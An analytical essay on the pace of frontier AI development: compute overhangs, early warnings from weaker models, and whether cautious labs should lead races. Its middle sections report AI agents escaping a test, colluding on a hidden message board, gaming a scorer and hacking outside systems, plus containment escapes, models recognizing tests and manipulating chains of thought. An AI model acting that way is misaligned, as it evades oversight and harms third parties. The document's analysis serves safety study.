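The spending has since grown much larger. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October 2026, their plans for the year totaled as much as $740 billion, based on the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

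The compute used to train each released model has grown much more slowly, at least at Anthropic. In December 2026 the company disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong). Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Most of the 2026 Claude models used at most about five times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas fourfold growth each year would have made training runs 64 times as large over three years.

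Anthropic's largest models probably used more. A commenter guessed about 3 × 10^26 operations for one of them, and 1.5 × 10^27 for a model that the company had delayed until January 2027. Developers use the rest of their chips for experiments and for running models for customers, but they could move many of those chips to a single training run if they had a strong enough reason. So even after three years of very fast growth, training runs could still suddenly get much larger.

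### Did fast scaling keep progress gradual?

To a large extent, capabilities rose steadily after 2023, as supporters of faster progress would hope. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score for each model. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous writer, describes frontier models' progress on the index as two roughly straight lines. The second is about twice as steep and begins in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

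Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also reports a speed-up around that time on three of four measures. The fourth is based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on that test stayed linear, possibly because developers hadn't focused their recent training on that kind of task.

A doubling of the pace is a big change, but much gentler than the jump people fear after a pause. It's hard to attribute this to fast scaling, though. Over the same few months in 2024, developers also made heavier use of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and let models use more compute when answering. The change in pace seems to have come at least partly from a new method, which might have arrived just as abruptly if developers had bought fewer chips.

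The record since 2023 doesn't show what would have happened with slower progress or a long pause. Capabilities might have risen just as smoothly with half the investment, and a two-year pause might have ended in a jump or in a slow recovery. Nobody has tried a long pause. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted two weeks at most, far too short for new chips to pile up.

### The 2026 acceleration

One measure, *pretraining loss*, did change abruptly. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

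Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for each token (a word or part of a word) in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

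A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69. If the probability were one quarter, the loss would be about 1.39, which is worse. Pachocki considers loss fundamental because he thinks most other AI techniques use the intelligence that comes from learning to predict well.

OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then fitted a trend to the results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change (e^0.022 ≈ 1.02) and by about 17 percent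 a year after it (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17).

The factor of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written news summary, METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The measurements are also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artifact. The blog's author doubts that it was, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

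Even if the factor of seven is right, AI isn't necessarily improving seven times as fast. The loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two models from that period, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss doesn't reflect this training.

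The opposite happened in 2026, when the loss fell sharply but the trend in the capability indexes didn't change at the same time. Techkoll reports that METR researchers have suggested an explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use a long series of tokens to work through a problem. Getting better at this can raise test scores without changing the loss much. OpenAI may have relied more on this kind of improvement at some times and more on lowering the loss at others.

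### Better research or stored-up compute?

The fall in loss matters to the overhang argument because it may have come partly from compute that OpenAI already had. Alternatively, AI models may have started to speed up AI research.

There is good evidence that coding agents help. Anthropic's contributors were completing eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* (2026) that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents had made its individual researchers more than twice as productive. METR also studied Anthropic's overall progress. According to Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), that progress roughly doubled in speed while training compute grew no faster than before, and METR guessed that AI was the main reason.

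nostalgebraist is skeptical of that explanation. OpenAI's progress on the ECI doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be responsible, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount. Anthropic may simply have started using reinforcement learning on a large scale a year later than OpenAI did.

These arguments concern Anthropic, whose loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more specific explanation for OpenAI. gw notes that the company had reportedly failed for two years to get good results from larger pretraining runs. Then, around March 2026, OpenAI's president described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, by gw's estimate, which would have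 been long enough for another large training run. In this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used a "compute overhang" that had built up. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

The timing favors gw's account. Help from AI would probably grow over many months as the models improved, whereas a solution to a long-standing problem could produce a sharp break like the one in February. Both explanations could be partly right, since AI may have helped with the later improvements. Without figures for the compute used for each model, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

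If gw is right, the clearest example of a compute overhang in recent AI happened at OpenAI while it was moving as fast as it could. The case resembles the optical cables more than the land speed record, because a technical problem held OpenAI back and several improvements then arrived together. Going fast doesn't prevent that kind of overhang. The episode also gives some support to fears about a pause, since OpenAI seems to have put its spare compute to use within months. But general capabilities stayed close to their trend, so the jump was much less dramatic than people usually warn about.

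An overhang can come from unused research as well as unused chips. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers who agreed to a limit on pretraining loss could keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could then catch up quickly.

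Anthropic's experience is also relevant to the objection to Heninger. If research there sped up without faster growth in compute, as METR believes, compute wasn't the only thing holding AI back. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research effort barely helps unless compute also grows faster. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute would eventually cap progress at several times today's pace.

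## Do weaker systems give useful warning, and is it acted on?

People who fear a sudden jump in capability do so largely because it would skip the weaker systems that developers could have learned from. The early-warning argument depends on learning from these systems in three steps. First, developers build and release AI early, so its faults appear while they do little damage. Second, researchers find the causes of these faults by studying real models instead of guessing about future ones. Third, companies, governments and the public respond before anyone builds a system whose faults could be catastrophic.

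Any of these steps can fail even if the others work. A weak model may lack the faults that matter in a strong one, researchers may fix a symptom and miss its cause, and people may see a warning and not act on it.

### Learning from real models

OpenAI's 2023 statement relied on all three steps. The company wanted experience running each generation of models in the real world, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong and planning "in a vacuum" was very difficult. It reported that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Gradual release would also give governments and the public time to try the technology and write rules for it. OpenAI said the dangers of release might at some point outweigh the benefits, in which case it would change its plans significantly.

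Later that year the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would stall alignment research, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. In her view, nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so researchers have to see what a model does, change something and look again. A pause would prevent them from doing this with the models that need it most.

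Belrose pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general-purpose AI to study. They worked on theory, argued on internet forums and ran small experiments. Belrose thought they achieved very little and that some of their ideas misled people for years. Later methods, such as training models on human feedback, came from work with large language models. These methods often made the models more useful as well as better behaved, so Belrose doubted that alignment research could make much progress if capabilities stopped advancing.

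The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker than it looks, because researchers then had no capable models. In a 2023 pause they would have had GPT-4, which was about six months old and not well understood by anyone. OpenAI had used the much weaker GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, an early success at getting a model to follow instructions, so researchers can evidently learn a lot from one generation of models before the next one exists.

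Amodei starts from a similar premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about 2026. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and wants more time to study them before stronger ones arrive.

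Both arguments imply that researchers need capable models. That may be a reason to build the first models worth studying, but it is a much weaker reason to hurry on to the next ones once those exist. Supporters of speed can reply that each generation has faults that the last one didn't, which is sometimes true. In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model that often kept trying when it met a restriction, including by looking for ways around it, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

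OpenAI found this out by letting a limited number of its own staff use the model. In another case, the model tried to clear stuck programs with a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it could run. IT Brief UK quoted the company's conclusion that tests before release remain essential but "deployment reveals behaviors they miss". This fits the first step of the argument, and the discovery didn't require a public release.

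### Gradual progress and fast progress

Gradual progress gives warning because, if each model is only slightly stronger than the last, somebody will probably see a fault in a mild form before it appears in a severe one. People often conflate this with the claim that fast progress gives warning, which doesn't follow, because progress can be gradual at almost any speed.

Suppose today's models are at level 4 on an invented scale of capability. Models at level 6 are the first to misbehave in ways that people notice, and models at level 9 are the first that could cause a catastrophe. The time available for a response is then

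time to respond = (9 − 6) ÷ (levels gained per year)

The table compares two steady speeds with a pause that ends in a jump.

| | Warning comes after | Danger comes after | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level a year | 2 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Two levels a year | 1 year | 2 years 6 months | 1 year 6 months |
| A three-year pause, then six levels a year | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 10 months | 6 months |

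Developers pass through the same levels and meet the same faults at either steady speed, but they have less time to respond at the faster one. Suppose that at the slower speed the warning comes after two years and the danger after five. At twice the speed, the warning comes after one year and the danger after two and a half. If an adequate response takes a year, doubling the speed cuts the time to spare by three quarters, from two years to six months.

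Fast progress looks good only in comparison with the pause, which leaves too little time for the response only because developers are assumed to gain six levels a year afterward. If they resumed at their old speed of one level a year, they would again have three years between warning and danger. The claim that fast progress gives more warning therefore depends on the overhang argument, and Heninger found little sign of such jumps after a pause in other technologies.

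Faster progress by a careful developer could also lengthen the warning if someone else were going to build dangerous AI by a fixed date whatever that developer did. If the careful developer reached level 6 early, everybody would have longer to prepare. This works only if its progress doesn't speed up its rivals, but AI companies copy each other's methods and compete for the same customers.

A developer that only wants earlier warnings can get them more easily by studying each model sooner and more thoroughly after training it, without speeding up the development of the next model.

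### The Hugging Face incident

The events of July 2026 are the best test of the argument so far. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models were working as *agents*, meaning they carried out long tasks by themselves using software tools. OpenAI had set up the test to keep most of them apart and off the internet. They got out, cooperated, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

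The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and why. According to Greenblatt's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

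According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already got the answer they needed by cheating. They had read online that the scorer would also check how they found it, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

For people who believe in early warnings, this incident was close to ideal. The agents pursued a trivial goal and did little lasting damage, but they had worked together on it for days against the intentions of everyone involved. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Some of the damage fell outside the company running the experiment, so developers who talk about finding faults while they do little harm can't assume that they will be the ones harmed.

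OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools didn't work. For example, one agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the original, copied it and got a high score. Those rewards probably made such behavior more likely.

That finding counts against part of Belrose's argument. Belrose argued that developers can adjust every connection inside a model, and that training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to harm people because the plan wouldn't help the model earn good feedback. In OpenAI's case, the bad behavior did help the model earn good feedback. Training removes behavior that the scoring penalizes, but the scoring can miss behavior the developers would object to if they saw it.

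The basic fault wasn't new, either. OpenAI recalls a game-playing AI from about a decade earlier that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing. Researchers have known since then that AI systems exploit badly designed rewards, and OpenAI says it has invested significantly in catching such tricks. So a harmless system revealed the problem about ten years in advance, and companies still hadn't solved it when AI systems became strong enough to break into other people's computers. The boat-racing system couldn't show, however, that hundreds of agents might work together to cheat.

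### Six weeks of missed signals

The incident also had its own warnings. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

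In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed the weaknesses they had found, wiping the board in the process, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the board wasn't apparent to the leaders handling the outage, even though another team had seen it in May. Within days the agents had built a new board. The serious break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11, about six weeks after the other team first saw the original board.

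OpenAI also had software that could have caught the agents in time. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, a record known as the *chain of thought*, and OpenAI was using other AI systems to check these records for signs of misbehavior, but not on this test. When it later ran the current version of the software on the test's records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

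The weaker systems gave usable warning, and the failure came at the third step. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how staff responded to early signs and passed them on, and doesn't say that anyone was rushed. An organization can mishandle a warning at any pace of development, but six weeks of confusion does more harm when the next model is three months away than when it is a year away.

### Two pauses and a change of mind

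OpenAI responded quickly to the break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it studied smaller ones. OpenAI also acted because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

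OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the compute used to run the monitored models. Staff are also now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Under that rule, the people on call on June 27 might have had to justify continuing rather than stopping.

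OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that parts of Astra's development and release were delayed by several weeks. OpenAI was releasing Astra by early September. On September 20, another research model escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

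The rules became stricter after the second escape. On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By November its strongest models were continually testing the barriers around them, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes a review before each model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

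The incident also influenced a competitor, Anthropic. Amodei says that the incident, along with how much AI was speeding up AI research, convinced him the industry had to slow down. He wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic had found similar but less severe cases in its own tests, and it committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.

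Two companies changed expensive practices after an incident that hurt nobody, which is better than a cynic would have predicted in 2023. The warnings led to a lot of security work but rather little extra time. OpenAI's two general pauses add up to less than four weeks, and the second escape came only about two months after the company discovered the first.

They also led people in charge of frontier AI to ask for slower progress. This is awkward for anyone who wants speed for the sake of the warnings, because a warning is useful only if somebody is willing to act on it, and slowing down is one of the main ways to act. Altman's 2023 plan allowed for a later slowdown, and anyone who accepts its argument that early progress is worthwhile for the warnings has to take that slowdown seriously when they arrive.

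### Explaining a warning away

Amodei says the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal and it can look like one company's mistake. The last reason is the weakest. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

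There are better reasons to discount the incident. OpenAI had told these agents to hack something, and it ran them without the safeguards it uses for customers. In a later experiment, the ordinary ChatGPT setup reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up kept trying riskier things.

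People could reasonably conclude either that OpenAI designed a bad test and should fix it, or that capable agents will behave like this whenever they get stuck and that people will give them impossible tasks again. OpenAI's response draws on both views. The company is training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents, but it acknowledges that future incidents may look different. If the training removes only the behavior already seen, the next warning could be harder to spot.

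Outsiders can't easily tell which view is right. OpenAI and METR had agreed to limit the investigation to the agents' behavior and reasoning related to the Hugging Face attack. The investigation didn't cover how well the safeguards had worked, and nearly all the data came from one week in July. METR has since called on companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones.

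The public might not have heard about the incident so soon if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. In September, Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company hadn't disclosed it. The 2023 case for gradual release has a gap, because it assumed that society would learn from products people use, and the model that did most of the damage in July was never a product. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that European incident-reporting duties may not have applied to the model for that reason.

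### How long the warning lasts

Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is a guess about a threat nobody has seen, but it gives some idea of how long the warning could last. If AI were improving half as fast, the same guess would be one to two years.

OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sightings in May to recognize what its agents were doing. A delay that long would use up nearly a third of a six-month warning but less than a sixth of a one-year warning. People would then still have to find out what went wrong, build safeguards and persuade other companies to adopt them.

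Some of this work may speed up along with AI. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day its human researchers worked, and the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. Faster research could produce faster fixes. But agents can't do much to speed up a legislature or settle an argument between companies about who should stop first. A company that relies on AI models to investigate other AI models also needs some assurance that the investigating models are working as intended.

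### Models that suspect a test

Tests give useful warning only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would elsewhere, which is becoming harder to assume. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

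A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does, so the figure doesn't mean that 96 percent of the results are worthless. Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring an effect by using tools that examine a model's internal activity. It found signs that suspicion of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from one set of tests, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

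A dangerous model will look safe if it behaves better when it suspects a test. But suspicion can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that nothing in the test is real. This seems to have happened at the institute in July 2026, when Mythos 5, an earlier model, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

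It is therefore easy to dismiss an alarming result by saying the model thought it was playing a game, and a reassuring one by saying it behaved well because it thought it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated. That seems right, since a model that mistakes real victims for simulated ones is dangerous whatever its intentions. There is no equally simple rule for interpreting good behavior.

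Reading a model's chain of thought used to help with this problem, because researchers could see why the model had acted as it did. In September Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing", Kahn reports. Advanced models can manipulate what they write in it, and they can complete some complex tasks without writing any reasoning at all. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

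According to the early-warning argument, each new generation of models is a better source of lessons than the last. This is partly true, since stronger models have faults that weaker ones are incapable of. But if models also get better at recognizing tests and reveal less of their reasoning, there may be a limited period in which they are capable enough to be worth studying and still fairly easy to understand. Faster progress would end that period sooner.

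## Is it safer for cautious developers to stay in front?

A company that takes a warning seriously may want to slow down, but its rivals may not. If it stops for a year and they carry on, it will end up with less money, fewer good researchers and older models to study. If it stays in front instead, it might set standards for other companies and governments to copy, and still have enough of a lead to take time for safety work when the danger is greatest.

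An important difference in the version about countries, usually the United States and China, is that no government can make both follow the same rules. An American company that loses its lead will probably lose it to another American company, and the US government could regulate both.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's version of the argument is the "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company can publish safety methods for others to adopt, attract talented people by behaving responsibly, and so push its competitors to match it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, other companies become much more interested in that practice.

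Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and he thinks the company's record supports the strategy.

There is some evidence that companies copy good practice. In 2023, Anthropic was the first to publish a detailed framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

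Anthropic's most successful piece of standard-setting is better evidence for setting an example than for staying in front, because Anthropic was behind when it started. The leading model at the time, September 2023, was OpenAI's GPT-4. Amodei agrees that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. The case for speed therefore depends on whether the extra influence from being first outweighs the extra acceleration, and nobody has measured either.

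### What Anthropic promises about pausing

The 2023 framework committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer study how to make it safe. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

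Under the policy, Anthropic's promises now depend on what its competitors do. The promises to delay cover "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or whose help has doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
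| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise turns the lead argument into a rule by committing Anthropic to use its lead for safety until the lead runs out. The promise will be hard to trigger, because competitors don't usually publish clear evidence about models they haven't released. It also expires when rivals get close, even if the model is still dangerous.

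None of the promises covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries people most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't commit to it. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

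Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he appreciated its honesty. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. That's true, but it means the original commitment was weaker than many people thought.

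Anthropic's reasoning is hard to fault when applied to one company, but every other company can reason the same way, and then nobody stops. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and says the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

### When does a bigger lead make a race safer?

One of the oldest race models, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is also the most favorable to the lead argument. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − s.

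A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. To win, the second team has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back as long as

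s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, without tempting anyone to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.25 reduces that chance to 20 percent.

A bigger lead makes the race safer, but only the gap between the first two teams matters. If every team gets faster by the same amount, the risk doesn't change. Slowing the second team helps as much as speeding up the first. All the teams have the same preferences, and the leader takes more precautions only because its lead allows it to.

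Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, because the two most capable teams are then usually closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 83 percent with two teams and 92 percent with five. With two teams, it is only 75 percent if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Knowing about a lead makes the two-team race safer only if the lead is more than half the maximum possible, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the teams see that they are close and cut corners on safety.

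*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, which raises the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

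In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. There is therefore no general answer to whether giving AI companies more chips would make them safer. The results are mainly about how many firms compete, not how far ahead one of them is. By the same logic, a lead would help if it caused rivals to give up or merge, but much less if they all kept racing.

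The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is less encouraging about leads. In its model, three identical labs each choose how much of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time with no lead.

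That prospect makes the labs move so fast that they get from models that automate software engineering to models that surpass human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize the labs' joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6 percent. The 75 percent is part of a scenario, not a finding. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent.

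If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is only 27 percent of what would be achieved by a common rule holding all three labs to the same research level. Most of it comes from the danger that the restrained lab no longer adds. On the paper's assumptions, the chance would fall to about 61 percent even if the other labs didn't slow down. Anthropic, by contrast, warns that a lone pause could make the world less safe.

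The disagreement is about whether a careful lab differs from its rivals. Gan assumes the labs are identical, so when one drops out, the others lose no safety research they were relying on. If the lab that stops was causing little of the danger and doing much of the useful safety work, stopping could easily do harm. Anthropic and most of its competitors would presumably describe themselves that way.

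Gan also has each lab choose one research level for the whole period, so the model can't represent a plan to race early and slow down later. The model does suggest that labs race largely because they hope to get ahead. If every lab in the model published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Real labs would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they did publish.

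### A lead as a budget of time

A careful leader can use the months of its lead to work on safety before another developer overtakes it. It can have more time than the lead itself. *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's companion paper about countries, explains that a follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it runs out of ideas to pick up.

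As an invented example, suppose the leader is 60 points ahead on some scale of capability and both sides gain 10 points a month. The follower gets 8 of its points from the leader's ideas and 2 from its own research. Its lag is six months. But if the leader halts, then by the time the gap is 30 points the follower is copying only 4 points' worth a month. By the paper's formula, which takes the follower's own research as constant:

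time to catch up = (60 ÷ 8) × ln(1 + 8 ÷ 2) ≈ 12 months

If the leader slows down while still gaining at least 2 points a month, its lead shrinks but the follower never overtakes it, because copying can't take the follower past the leader.

The same formula shows whether it is worth going faster now to have more time later. Suppose AI becomes dangerous 120 points above the leader's current level. The leader stops just short of that level and does safety work until the follower catches up.

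| Leader's speed | Gets there after | Can then wait for | Follower gets there after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points a month | 24 months | 7 months | 31 months |
| 10 points a month | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 20 points a month | 6 months | 15 months | 21 months |

Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 points a month gives the leader about three more months to work with nearly dangerous models, but six fewer months before those models exist. This is worthwhile only if the later months are worth nearly twice as much as the earlier ones. They may well be, as Paul Christiano argued about overhangs. But if the rival responds by doubling its own research speed to 4 points a month, the leader can wait only about 11 months, less than if it had never sped up.

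*Agreements Have a Clock* takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*: an American lead of four to eight months, and roughly a year for a rival to catch up if the leader stopped. Assuming a six-month lead, Gan calculates that the follower must be getting about 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. Nobody has measured that share directly. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which gives people who value the lead a strong reason to support chip export controls.

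In the paper's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If the leader alone uses the whole budget, pausing for 12 months while it continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, nearly as low as the 27 percent if both countries pause for 12 months.

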